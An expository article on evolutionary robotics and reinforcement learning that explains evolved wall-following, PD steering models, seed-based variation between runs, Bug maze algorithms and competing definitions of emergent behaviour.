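# Wall-following and other emergent control strategies in evolved agents, and how to tell them from lucky results

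## How controllers are evolved and what can vary between runs

Evolutionary robotics builds robot controllers by artificial selection. A controller, which many papers call a policy, is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses, and any memory it has, into actions. A very simple example is the circuit in a refrigerator that switches the compressor on and off according to the temperature. The engineer writes a scoring function rather than the controller itself, generates many controllers at random, tests each one on the robot, and breeds the next generation from those that scored best. After a few hundred generations, the robot often does the task well, and it may do so in a way the engineer didn't expect.

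A wheeled robot might be evolved to reach the far end of a maze, with a score that rewards only progress towards the exit. In the last generation, the robot with the best controller moves along the left-hand wall until it is out. This is a strategy if the robot senses the wall and steers by it, but a controller without that ability could also happen to fit this maze, from this starting square, on this attempt. A video of the run cannot show which explanation is right, because the two cases can look identical.

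Wall-following, in which a robot keeps sensory contact with a large fixed surface and moves along it, is a plausible strategy for such a robot. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, described it as particularly common among robots whose sensors are reliable only at close range. They thought it satisfactory in restricted settings but too limited for more sophisticated navigation.

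### Origins and present state of the field

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that machines able to adapt and learn would be too difficult for a person to design, and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. Algorithms modelled on natural evolution followed soon afterwards, but experiments on the behaviour of autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), at the University of Sussex, published an early statement of the method in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, and Floreano, in *Evolutionary Robotics*, credits them with naming the field. The Sussex group favoured evolution because the parts of a robot's controller interact, both internally and through the world, and they expected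 those interactions to become too complex for a designer to foresee. A group in Lausanne was soon evolving controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, list wall-following among the behaviours that researchers had evolved for real robots.

Neuroevolution is the branch of the field that evolves neural networks. In *neuroevolution book*, Miikkulainen (2025) announced *Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design*, written with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha, as the first textbook of its kind. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) presents neuroevolution as a flexible alternative to gradient-based training for setting a network's weights, its wiring or both. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) evolves only the connection weights of a very small network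 of fixed shape. It notes that roboticists who use neuroevolution treat the network as a black box and generally need no special knowledge of the task. The maze puzzle arises because the method neither requires nor produces an explanation of how to do the task.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolution starts from a set of genomes, each a string of characters or numbers that describes one controller. In the simplest arrangement, the controller is a neural network of fixed shape, and the genome lists a weight for each connection, such as how strongly the left distance sensor drives the right wheel. Cliff and colleagues let the genome's length vary so that evolution could add or remove neurons and links, and they used a separate stretch of it to set the direction and angle of view of the robot's two light sensors. Other researchers evolve the text of a program instead of a network. The first genomes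 are usually random, so the first robots behave at random.

The experimenter decodes each genome into a controller and tests it in a trial, which is one run from one starting condition to success, failure or time-out. Some experimenters run trials on physical robots. Others simulate mass, friction and collisions, which makes large populations and many generations practical.

Each controller receives a fitness score after its trial. In Floreano and Keller's examples, the score depends on how fast and straight the robot moves, or on how often it collides with obstacles. When trials differ in difficulty, a single trial is a poor guide, so an experimenter can average several. The textbook's chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes a simulated two-legged walker that crosses newly generated terrain in each trial. Its fitness is the mean total reward over 16 trials, to keep a weak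 controller from advancing because of one easy terrain.

The next step is to select which controllers reproduce. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a minimal version that starts with 100 random sets of weights, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with offspring of those 20. It then scores the new population and repeats the process until some controller is good enough. Keeping only a fixed top fraction works fast, but it can leave the population with little variety. The next chapter, *The Basics*, lists less strict rules. In a tournament, for instance, a few controllers drawn at random compete and the fittest becomes a parent, so a middling controller can still reproduce if the others drawn are weaker.

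Offspring differ from their parents through crossover and mutation. Crossover builds a child by taking each weight from one parent or the other. Parents with weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9, −0.4), for example, might produce a child with (0.8, 0.9, −0.4). Mutation then picks a weight at random and changes it at random, say from 0.9 to 0.7. Crossover of this sort only recombines values already in the population, so new values come from mutation.

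During this cycle, no one examines how a controller got its score. Two controllers with equal fitness are equally likely to be selected, even if one uses the wall to steer and the other drives a fixed course that happens to run beside it.

The controller that steers by the wall uses closed-loop control, because it acts on current sensor readings and the effects of each action shape the next one. Someone walking down a dark hallway with one hand on the wall does the same, correcting course when the hand presses harder. The controller on the fixed course shows open-loop behaviour. It runs the same sequence of actions regardless of its sensor readings, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer that comes on even when it's raining. A controller with sensors can still be open-loop, because selection may have left the weights on the sensor connections too weak for any reading to change what the wheels do.

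### Reinforcement learning

Many navigation agents come from reinforcement learning, which improves a single controller by trial and error. At each step the agent acts and receives a reward, which may be zero for long stretches, and the algorithm adjusts the controller so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, sets out the rule for Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward that the agent can expect after it takes action a in situation s. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

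Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ possible there. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The large bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate. Other algorithms adjust the network's weights directly along a gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

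Evolution uses none of this step-by-step information and compares only the total reward from each trial. This wastes information when every step brings a useful reward, and reinforcement learning often needs fewer trials in those tasks. If the only signal is success or failure at the end, it is hard to work out which of several hundred earlier actions caused the result, but evolution doesn't require this step.

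On the walker task, PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged about 240 to 250 points over 100 random terrains, while the evolved controller passed the 300 that counts as solving the task. Evolution came out ahead because of more careful scoring, which averaged results over 16 trials. Without that averaging, the best evolved walker scored only 220 to 230.

Nor is the border between the two families sharp. In natural evolution strategies, which *The Basics* also covers, the algorithm draws N controllers z₁ to z_N from a probability distribution with adjustable parameters θ, measures the fitness F of each, and uses the scores to estimate a gradient:

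∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ F(zᵢ) ∇ log π(zᵢ, θ)

J(θ) is the average fitness of controllers drawn from the distribution, and π(z, θ) is the probability density of drawing controller z. A step along this gradient shifts the distribution towards controllers that scored well. A hybrid called evolutionary reinforcement learning combines evolution with gradient-based training more explicitly. It periodically copies a gradient-trained agent into an evolving population, where the agent competes on the same terms as the other members.

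For the maze puzzle, it hardly matters which family of methods produced the robot. Both work from reward alone, so a policy that follows the wall and reaches the exit is rewarded either way, and neither method produces an explanation of why the policy succeeded.

### Four sources of variation

Asking whether the maze result would happen again is ambiguous, because four things can change between one result and the next.

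A seed is the starting number that determines every number a computer's random number generator will produce. The training seed fixes the random choices in one evolutionary or learning run, including the first genomes, which parents are paired, and which weights mutate. Changing the training seed changes how the population evolves, so the run may produce a wall-follower, a robot that keeps to the middle of the corridor, or one that never gets out of the first dead end.

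The evaluation seed fixes the random values in a trial of a finished controller, such as sensor noise. Cliff and colleagues added noise to every unit of their simulated networks, so the same controller, started twice from the same position, could take different paths. In a simulation with no randomness, the evaluation seed has no effect and repeating a trial adds no information. With physical robots, noise is always present and experimenters cannot replay it.

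The starting condition is the position, heading and layout at the start of a trial. Position and heading alone can decide the outcome. For example, a controller that always turns left when it first touches a wall may find the exit if it starts facing north but circle a pillar forever if it starts facing south.

The layout of the walls is part of the starting condition, but it deserves separate treatment because starting a robot from a hundred places in one maze shows very little about how it would fare in another. The robot in the puzzle has run in only one maze, unlike the walker, which met new terrain in every trial.

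*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises researchers to consider setting separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that they can change a network's initial weights, for example, while keeping the start states fixed. If a program draws everything from one seed, a new seed changes the first genomes, the noise and the starting positions together, and nobody can tell which of them changed the result.

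### A reliable controller and a reliable method

"It works reliably" can be a claim about the robot or about the procedure that produced it. An experimenter can test whether a controller is reliable by freezing it and varying the evaluation seed, the starting position and the layout. Testing whether the method reliably produces such controllers requires repeating the whole of evolution with new training seeds and examining the result of each run. A thousand more trials of the maze robot would not help show that the method is reliable, because they all test the product of a single run.

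The walker's benchmark tests a controller, which must average above 300 points over 100 consecutive random trials. One of the experiments that Floreano and Keller describe is a good model for gathering evidence about a method. Groups of small robots earned fitness by pushing tokens to a wall, and in one condition every token was too large for a robot to move alone. Cooperative pushing evolved in all 20 independent replicates. Because each replicate evolved from scratch, this result is strong evidence that the set-up leads to cooperation, but it doesn't show how dependable any one group of robots was.

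Members of a population are related, so they don't count as independent results. The Lausanne experiments on collision-free driving used three independent populations of 80 individuals, so the 240 individuals in each generation came from only three runs. In the algorithm that Cliff and colleagues favoured, the population is always a fairly uniform species, and 80 wall-followers in one such population may have inherited the habit from a single ancestor.

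The effect of the training seed is best documented for reinforcement learning. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and ten different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a related result by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games. With five runs per task and no allowance for statistical uncertainty, a worthless change to an algorithm appears to help in about half of all comparisons. Results may well vary at least as much with evolution, since *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* reports that repeated runs from scratch tend to produce more diverse policies with evolution than with reinforcement learning. If that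 holds for mazes too, one evolved wall-follower is weak evidence of what its method usually produces.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating the random seed as a tuneable hyperparameter, a setting the researcher adjusts until the results look good. Someone who needs one working robot can still run evolution twenty times with different seeds and keep the best controller, provided that fresh trials confirm its quality. But publishing that best run as typical of the method would misrepresent the method.

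Pooled results can completely hide differences between runs. Suppose ten runs each yield one controller, each controller is tested in 100 trials, and 500 of the 1,000 trials succeed. Five controllers might always succeed while the other five always fail, or all ten might succeed about half the time. Only the ten separate success rates can distinguish these cases. In the first case, chance determines whether a run produces a dependable controller, but a short test would identify one. In the second, none of the controllers is dependable.

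## Wall-following as feedback control

A robot follows a wall when it moves along the wall and steers to keep some relation to it, usually a distance, near a fixed value. *High-frequency steering maneuvers mediated by tactile cues* (Camhi and Johnson, 1999) describes how the American cockroach detects a wall with its antennae and keeps a constant distance from it while walking or running. Control engineers call such a distance the controlled variable, a quantity that an agent's actions hold near some value despite disturbances such as a slipping wheel or a bend in the wall.

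The robot has to steer away from the wall when it is too close and back towards it when it is too far. In *Chaotic Transitions in Wall Following Robots*, Bullen and Ranjan (2009) simulated a robot that turns right when its distance sensor reads less than a set range and left when it reads more. If the set range equals the sensor's maximum range, the robot can never turn left, and it tends to circle or drive off in a straight line. The controller does not need to store the target distance as a number. A robot that curves gently left in open space and turns right whenever something is near will settle at the distance where the two turns balance, and an evolved network can hold a distance in the same way.

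Other behaviours also keep a robot beside a wall, but they produce different responses when the wall moves. If the left wall of a corridor shifts outward by half a metre, a robot following that wall turns left until it regains its distance. A robot that only avoids obstacles drives straight on, because nothing is too close. One that centres itself between the walls moves left by a quarter of a metre, to the new midline. A robot following a stored path doesn't react.

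Following a stored path may also involve feedback, which can cause confusion. *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation* describes a computer that steers live beetles along predetermined paths by electrical stimulation. The computer repeatedly measures the angle between the beetle's heading and the next point on the path and stimulates one antenna at a frequency proportional to that angle. This is closed-loop control of the beetle's direction, but it doesn't use information about any wall beside the path.

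### The simplest model

Let d be the robot's distance from a straight wall, D the target distance and v its constant forward speed. The heading h is the angle between the direction of travel and the wall, in radians, and it is positive when the robot points away from the wall. The distance grows at the rate v·sin h. For small angles sin h is nearly h, with an error of only 0.5% at 10 degrees, so

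d′ = v·h

The steering rule sets how fast the heading changes:

h′ = −a(d − D) − b·h

The gain a turns the robot towards the wall when it is too far out and away when it is too close. The gain b turns it back parallel to the wall. Differentiating the first equation gives d″ = v·h′. Substituting the steering rule, and replacing h with d′/v, gives

d″ + b·d′ + v·a(d − D) = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring with friction. The product v·a acts as the stiffness of the spring, b acts as the friction, and D is the position of rest. Its solutions are built from exponentials e^(st), where

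s = (−b ± √(b² − 4va)) / 2

If a and b are both positive, the robot always returns to the target distance. It overshoots and oscillates if b² is less than 4va. If b² is greater than 4va, it returns without oscillating, but slowly when b is large. At b² = 4va the loop is critically damped, which gives the fastest return without oscillation for a given va.

Take v = 0.5 m/s, a = 2 and b = 2. Then 4va = 4 = b², so the loop is critically damped and s = −1. If something shifts the robot 0.2 m outwards while it is running parallel to the wall, the remaining error after t seconds is

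d − D = 0.2(1 + t)e^(−t)

This falls to 0.01 m, a reduction of 95%, after about 4.7 seconds, by which time the robot has moved about 2.4 m along the wall. Its heading never exceeds about 8 degrees, so the small-angle approximation holds. Changing only b gives very different results:

| b | What happens after the 0.2 m displacement |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | The robot swings in and out, and the swings double about every 2.8 s |
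| 0 | It swings 0.2 m to either side of the target distance indefinitely |
| 0.5 | It returns, but first overshoots by about 9 cm |
| 2 | It removes 95% of the error in about 4.7 s, without overshoot |
| 5 | It removes 95% of the error in about 14.6 s, without overshoot |

An overshoot of 9 cm is a collision if the target distance is less than that. If a is negative, a robot that is too far out turns further out and leaves the wall permanently. If a is zero and b is positive, the robot straightens up parallel to the wall and stays at whatever distance it has reached. It controls its heading but not its distance, although it would look like a wall-follower in a video.

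The condition for critical damping also depends on speed. At 2 m/s the same gains make v·a equal to 4, and the robot overshoots by about 16% of the displacement. A controller that settles smoothly at one speed can therefore weave at another.

An open-loop robot does not return in this way. If it sets off 2 degrees away from parallel to the wall, it drifts about 0.35 m over 10 m and keeps drifting. With the closed loop of the worked example, the same error moves the robot at most about 6 mm from its target distance before it comes back. In a 1 m corridor, however, the open-loop robot drifts only 3.5 cm, which an observer could easily miss. Pushing the robot off its line shows the difference much sooner than waiting for it to drift.

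Feedback doesn't remove every error. If one wheel runs slightly fast and adds a constant turning rate c, the robot settles at D + c/a instead of D. With a = 2 and c = 0.02 radians per second, the error stays at 1 cm. Without feedback, the same fault takes the robot about 2 m off course in 20 seconds.

### How a robot gets its damping

A sensor that reads only the present sideways distance doesn't measure heading relative to the wall. Without heading information, the gain b is zero and the robot weaves indefinitely. A controller with some memory can infer heading by comparing successive distance readings, because the rate of change d′ is v·h. Steering by both distance and its rate of change is proportional-derivative (PD) control.

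A controller without memory can get the same effect from a sensor that points forwards. Lee, Sponberg and colleagues (2008), in *Templates and Anchors for Antenna-Based Wall Following in Cockroaches and Robots*, model an antenna that measures the distance to the wall at a point ℓ ahead of the body. For small angles the reading is d + ℓ·h, so it is larger when the robot points away from the wall. Steering in proportion to this reading alone gives

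h′ = −a(d − D) − aℓ·h

which is the original rule with b = aℓ. In the worked example, a sensor reaching 1 m ahead would supply all the damping. Selection could produce damped wall-following merely by changing a sensor's angle, without evolving any circuit for measuring change.

Cockroaches appear to follow walls using both their distance from the wall and how fast that distance is changing. In *Task level control of rapid wall following*, Cowan, Lee and Full (2006) covered the eyes of American cockroaches with nail polish, startled them into running along a wall, and filmed them as they met a section angled at 30 or 45 degrees. They fitted a model of the turning to 59 trials from 11 animals. Steering by distance alone matched the data only with a look-ahead of about 9 cm, although the longest antenna measured under 5 cm. Adding the rate of change gave a good fit with a realistic look-ahead.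 When they removed the rate term from the fitted model, the simulated insect alternated between hitting the wall and swinging far out into the open.

The evidence against steering by distance alone is probably somewhat weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Cowan and colleagues discarded trials in which the body hit the angled wall or strayed more than 2.5 cm while running along it. A distance-only controller would produce those failures, so the remaining trials favour a better-damped one. They say the results support PD control without proving it, since more elaborate controllers could also fit.

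Lee and colleagues then looked for the two signals in the antenna. They held four cockroaches still, pushed a small section of wall against the antenna and recorded the antenna's nerve activity in 200 trials. Activity peaked at about 180% of its baseline around 100 milliseconds after the push began, then settled about 3% above baseline while the antenna stayed bent. The brief peak is consistent with a signal of the wall's approach speed, and the small lasting rise with a signal of its distance.

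Researchers also tested the cockroach's fitted gains, rescaled for size and speed, on a wheeled robot with an artificial antenna. The robot followed a wall around a 30-degree bend at 0.5 m/s in 30 trials. It took 0.60 seconds to make most of the turn, compared with 0.50 in the model, but overshot by only 2.5%, compared with 17.3% in the model. It also ran 1 to 2 cm farther from the wall than its 17 cm target, probably because the stiff antenna pushed against the wall. A constant turning rate produces the same kind of permanent error in the linear model.

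### Where the simple model fails

The model assumes that the wheels respond to a reading immediately. If the steering responds to both distance and heading T seconds late, the loop in the worked example is stable only if T is below about 0.65 seconds. With a longer delay, the robot corrects errors it no longer has, and each swing is larger than the last. At 2 m/s the limit falls to about 0.36 seconds.

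A heavy body also adds lag, because it takes time to start and stop turning. In Lee and colleagues' stability conditions, a cockroach steering by distance alone needs a look-ahead longer than v/α, where v is its speed and α is the rate at which its turning dies away by itself, so the required look-ahead grows in proportion to speed. Cowan and colleagues calculated that neural delays of 30 milliseconds or more would rule out stable steering by distance alone, and the cockroach takes about that long to respond.

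Corners break the assumption that the robot's angle to the wall stays small. At an outside corner the wall ends, and a sideways sensor's reading jumps. At an inside corner the robot may hit the wall ahead before the sideways reading changes. Physical details that the model leaves out can also decide the result. Lee and colleagues' robot failed on bends sharper than about 40 degrees because the rigid support inside its antenna caught on the wall.

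A robot following a wavy wall can take an irregular path even when it has no noise, delay or memory. Bullen and Ranjan describe a simulation by Mesburger and Hubler of a robot following a wall shaped like a sine wave. With a narrow field of view, the robot's path repeated along the wall. Widening the view led to period doubling, in which the path takes two wavelengths to repeat, then four, and so on, until it became chaotic. A chaotic path never repeats, although fixed rules determine every step, and two robots that start at almost the same point eventually take quite different paths.

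Bullen and Ranjan replaced the sine wave with square, triangular and sawtooth walls. Their robot moved at constant speed and steered by the distance to the nearest point within its field of view. On a flat wall it ran steadily however wide the view was. Chaos first appeared in their plots at a total view of about 68 degrees on the triangular wall and about 90 degrees on the square wall. The sawtooth wall produced a full transition to chaos only at about 340 degrees. As the view widened, the chaotic patterns died down at about 180 degrees and then returned.

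Bullen and Ranjan found slight chaos even with narrow views, where the path looked stable, and suggested that the sharp corners might be responsible. The robot's path varied unpredictably, but only within a narrow channel along the wall. An irregular path is therefore compatible with real wall-following, and a small change in the starting position can alter the details of the route without any failure of control.

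These results come from a very idealised robot. It could switch instantly from a hard left turn to a hard right one, which it did when a piece of wall left its view. The simulated wall also didn't stop it from moving. A real robot's inertia would smooth some of those switches, so the angles at which chaos begins probably don't apply to hardware.

### Why following a boundary solves mazes

An agent can find the exit of a maze by keeping a set distance from a wall, even though that distance gives no information about where the exit is. In a simply connected maze, all the walls join one another or the outer boundary, and no passage forms a loop. Someone who enters and keeps one hand on the wall will follow the whole connected wall if necessary, and so must reach any exit on it. They pass along each corridor at most twice, once on each side. Following the wall reduces a search over an area to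 a walk along a line, which requires no map, memory or knowledge of the exit's position.

This one-hand rule works in every simply connected maze, whereas a memorised sequence of turns works only in mazes with the same turns. The rule can also work in a maze with islands, which are walls detached from the rest, if both the entrance and the exit lie on the outer wall. If the goal is on or inside an island, a robot following the outer wall never reaches it. A robot that starts beside an island circles that island forever. The robot can also miss a goal in the middle of an open floor, because the goal may not be near any wall.

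The Pledge algorithm handles the case where a robot starts beside a detached wall. The robot picks a compass direction and drives that way until it hits a wall, then follows the wall while adding up its turns. It leaves the wall only when the total is zero, counting a full turn as 360 degrees rather than zero. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, point out that this gets a robot past detached walls, but the robot can still miss a goal in open space because it has no information about where the goal is.

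Bug algorithms add that information. The robot travels straight towards a goal and follows the boundary of any obstacle it meets, and each algorithm has a leaving rule that determines when to stop following the obstacle. An intuitive rule is to leave as soon as the way towards the goal is clear. McGuire and colleagues describe this "common sense" algorithm and note that it can fail in complicated layouts. For instance, a hooked obstacle can send the robot back to the same piece of wall repeatedly.

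Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, found rules for when to leave a wall that guarantee the robot reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Their robot is a point on a plane that has a touch sensor, a few words of memory, and the coordinates of both itself and the goal. The obstacles can have any shape, as long as each has a boundary of finite length, no two touch, and any finite area contains only finitely many of them.

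In the Bug1 algorithm, the robot heads straight for the goal until it hits an obstacle. It then follows the entire boundary, recording the point nearest the goal, returns to that point by the shorter way round, and sets off for the goal again. The robot always leaves an obstacle closer to the goal than the point where it hit, and it meets the next obstacle closer still. It therefore never returns to an obstacle it has left, and because only finitely many obstacles lie within its starting distance of the goal, it must eventually arrive if the goal is reachable. If the straight line from the nearest point leads directly back into the same obstacle, that obstacle separates the robot from the goal, and the robot can stop.

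Bug2 uses a fixed line from the start to the goal. When the robot hits an obstacle, it follows the boundary until it reaches a point on the line that is closer to the goal than where it hit and has a clear path ahead. It then continues along the line. If it returns to where it hit without finding such a point, the goal is unreachable. Researchers have since compared blind agents trained by reinforcement learning with a Bug algorithm.

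The two algorithms have different worst cases. Let L be the distance from start to goal, pᵢ the perimeter of obstacle i, and nᵢ the number of times that the line from start to goal crosses that obstacle's boundary. The path lengths satisfy

Bug1 ≤ L + 1.5 Σ pᵢ

Bug2 ≤ L + Σ nᵢpᵢ/2

Suppose a goal is 10 m away and a square pillar with 2 m sides stands squarely across the straight line to it. With Bug2, the robot goes half-way round the pillar and travels 12 m in total. With Bug1, it goes all the way round and then half-way round again, travelling 20 m. If a maze-like obstacle crosses the line many times, Bug2's path can be much longer than Bug1's because the robot may repeat parts of the boundary. McGuire and colleagues give the limit on Bug2's path length as L + Σ pᵢ, but Lumelsky and Stepanov prove that smaller limit only for layouts where neither the start nor the goal lies in an obstacle's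 recess or a space it encloses.

Lumelsky and Stepanov show that for any algorithm working with such local information, some layout forces a long detour, with a path of practically L + Σ pᵢ or more. Bug1 is guaranteed to arrive at any reachable target, but *Multidimensional online robot motion* notes that its path can be arbitrarily long compared with the shortest one.

The proofs also assume that the robot's information about the goal is correct. LaValle (2020), in *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments*, lists two sensors for these algorithms: a very short-range one for the boundary and a goal sensor that gives exact distance and direction. A wheeled robot indoors often has to estimate its position from the rotation of its wheels, and small errors in that estimate accumulate as it moves, which is known as odometry drift. McGuire and colleagues ran several Bug algorithms in hundreds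 of simulated indoor layouts and found that performance fell sharply with sensor noise, most noticeably with odometry drift. Drift doesn't affect the robot's measurement of its distance to a nearby wall, so the robot can follow the boundary accurately and still leave it in the wrong place.

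## What it means for an evolved behaviour to be emergent

Researchers often call wall-following emergent when nobody programmed the robot to do it. The word suggests that the whole does something nobody put into the parts, but people have used it loosely. The roboticist R. C. Arkin complained in 1998 that they often invoked it "in an almost mystical sense". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère feared that such overuse would bring the research into disrepute, and proposed a test for when the label is justified.

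Ronald and colleagues modelled their test for emergence on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing asked whether a person in conversation with a machine could tell it from a human being, instead of defining intelligence. Ronald and colleagues ask whether a well-informed observer is surprised, and likewise leave emergence undefined.

### Design, observation and surprise

The test involves a designer and an observer, who can be the same person. The design clause requires the designer to have built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language called L1. Under the observation clause, the observer must know this design fully but describe the running system's behaviour over time in a different language, L2. The surprise clause requires that the causal link between the two descriptions not be obvious to the observer. A "language" here is a vocabulary,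 such as one for single moves or one for large-scale patterns.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. On each move it goes forward one cell. If the new cell is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. If it is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The rules contain nothing about patterns or long-range directions, and the highway surprises even an observer who knows them, so it passes the test for emergence.

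A wall-following robot by Luc Steels runs two simple behaviours at once, one that avoids obstacles and one that seeks walls, and the combination makes it follow walls. The terms used to design the robot differ from those used to describe what it does, but Ronald and colleagues concluded that it fails their test for emergence because the result is not surprising. Anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce it.

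Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, by contrast, count wall-following as emergent when robots acquire it by evolution. For these robots, L1 is the language of sensor readings and motor actions, while L2 contains terms such as "obstacle avoidance" and "wall-following". The observer knows the building blocks but is still surprised by what the evolved robot does with them. They add that the gap between the two languages is even wider if the controller is a neural network. Two robots could therefore take identical paths along a wall, but only the evolved robot's behaviour would count as emergent.

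Ronald and Sipper reached this verdict about evolutionary robotics in general, without examining a particular controller. They say the surprise centres on the evolutionary process and in many cases carries over to the behaviours it produces. It need not always do so. Evolution might produce a network in which only two connections matter, one turning the robot away from a near wall and the other turning it back towards a distant one. An observer who looked at the weights could deduce wall-following as easily as from Steels's two behaviours, so the robot's behaviour would fail the test, however remarkable it was that random variation had found it.

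### When the fitness function names the behaviour

Ronald and Sipper also say that experimenters usually state the fitness function in L2, the language of observation. They don't pursue this point, but it weakens their verdict. The experimenter designs the fitness function as well as the robot, so if the function already describes wall-following, an observer who knows the design has little reason to be surprised when the robot follows walls.

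Koza (1994), in *Evolution of a subsumption architecture that performs a wall following task*, used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to produce a program that follows the wall of an irregular room. A human programmer had already written one for this task in the subsumption style, which arranges simple behaviours in layers so that some can override others. Koza describes the fitness measure as the way to communicate the task to the computer. He also writes that the solution "emerges" from selection and crossover, but in that sense everything evolution produces is emergent, including behaviour the experimenter requested in detail.

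Lin, Wang and Lin (2018), in *Interval Type-2 Neural Fuzzy Controller-Based Navigation of Cooperative Load-Carrying Mobile Robots*, expressed the request numerically. They trained an e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across, on a course with straight walls and several kinds of corner. A fuzzy controller, whose rules can apply partially, converted four infrared distance readings into two wheel speeds. A search algorithm that works on a population of candidates adjusted the controller's parameters.

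The fitness function had three parts. One was the shortfall in the distance that the robot travelled. Another was its average error in distance from the wall,

(1/T) Σ |S(t) − 4 cm|

where S(t) is the side sensor's reading at time step t and T is the number of steps. Both are zero in a perfect run. The remaining part used two sensors set 45 degrees apart to assess whether the robot was parallel to the wall. The two wall terms correspond closely to the quantities in the linear steering rule, the distance error d − D and the heading h. Selection was therefore acting on the controlled variable itself, with the target value supplied by the experimenters.

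*Evolutionary learning of a fuzzy controller for wall-following behavior in mobile robotics*, by Mucientes, Moreno, Bugarín and colleagues, used a genetic algorithm to learn fuzzy rules from examples spread evenly over the range of the input variables, so that the quality of the behaviour would not depend on a particular environment. This removes the danger that the rules suit only one training room, but it can't show how a real robot will cope with wheel slip or delay.

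The emergence test does not distinguish surprise at what a robot does from surprise at how its controller does it. A fitness function that specifies the behaviour removes only the first kind, so an observer of any of these systems might still be surprised by how the controller works. Lin and colleagues' robot, for example, follows walls as expected, but it may be very hard to see how a set of fuzzy rules carries it smoothly round a sharp corner.

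### How long the surprise lasts

Surprise also depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues accept this and give the flocking of simulated birds as an example. Each bird steers to avoid crowding its neighbours, to match their average heading and to stay near their average position. In 1987 the resulting flocks were a clear case of emergence. They suggest that by the late 1990s one could argue that flocking no longer counted as emergent, because its wide use in computer graphics had removed the surprise.

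They also anticipate the objection that people are easily surprised. They reply that what matters is how quickly the surprise fades, which depends on how hard the observer has to work to connect L1 with L2. An evolved robot may go on puzzling the person who built it, unlike a conjuring trick, which stops being puzzling once someone explains it.

Ronald and Sipper illustrate this lasting puzzlement with an imaginary engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. In tests, the robot removes 72% of the items it finds. The client is delighted, but the engineer cannot fully explain its performance in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms. To make it work in a different setting, the engineer can only evolve it again on site. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expected the method to work but cannot say why it did.

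Matarić (2007) argues in *The Robotics Primer* that surprise is an unsuitable criterion for emergence, however long the surprise lasts. In her view, a behaviour either is emergent or isn't, so it should not count as emergent only the first time someone sees it. She points out that a flying aeroplane would astonish a prehistoric person, while most people today take it for granted without understanding how it stays up.

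Her example distinguishes two ways surprise can end, through familiarity and through understanding. The reply about lasting surprise deals fairly well with familiarity, since a passenger who is used to flying still can't connect the design of the wings to the flight, but it doesn't deal with understanding. If researchers work out how an evolved network keeps its distance from the wall, the behaviour stops being emergent although the robot has not changed. The verdict on flocking is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Use in computer graphics made flocks familiar, but it did not necessarily make it easier to deduce a flock's motion from the three rules.

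Ronald and colleagues offer a way to make surprise easier to judge. They take it from Peter Cariani, who described emergence as the deviation of a physical system's behaviour from an observer's model of it. A researcher who holds this view would want to write down her expectations before the experiment, so that other people could compare them with the result. Before evolving a maze robot, for instance, she might list the strategies she thinks could score well. If wall-following is on the list, it would be odd to call it a surprise afterwards.

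### Emergence without surprise

Steels considered his robot's wall-following emergent, contrary to the verdict it later received. By his definition, as Ronald and colleagues report it, a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe its components. The robot had no sensor for equal distance from the wall, and neither of its two behaviours used that quantity, so only an observer needs that category. The definition does not depend on whether anyone expected the behaviour.

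Steels was more broadly interested in emergent functionality, in which parts interact to produce a useful function that no single part performs. His *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation* explored the idea with simulated agents that search a distant planet for samples of a valuable rock without knowing where it is. Brooks described his group's research at MIT in similar terms. They built robots from behaviours that each connected sensing to action, and planning and learning appeared only in the operation of the complete system. He noted that in the traditional approach, engineers build the functional modules and the behaviours emerge. Whether something counts as emergent therefore depends partly on which building blocks the designer chose.

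Matarić (1990), in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, applied this approach to Toto, a physical robot that sensed its surroundings by sonar. Toto's lowest layer was a set of reflex-like rules that together produced what she called emergent boundary-tracing. The next layer picked out landmarks from the robot's own motion, and the top layer assembled them into a map. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes over 40 trials in a cluttered office over two months, in which a marker on the robot's base drew its path on the tiled floor. The boundary tracing was hardly an accident, since it was part of the basic navigation on which the other layers were built.

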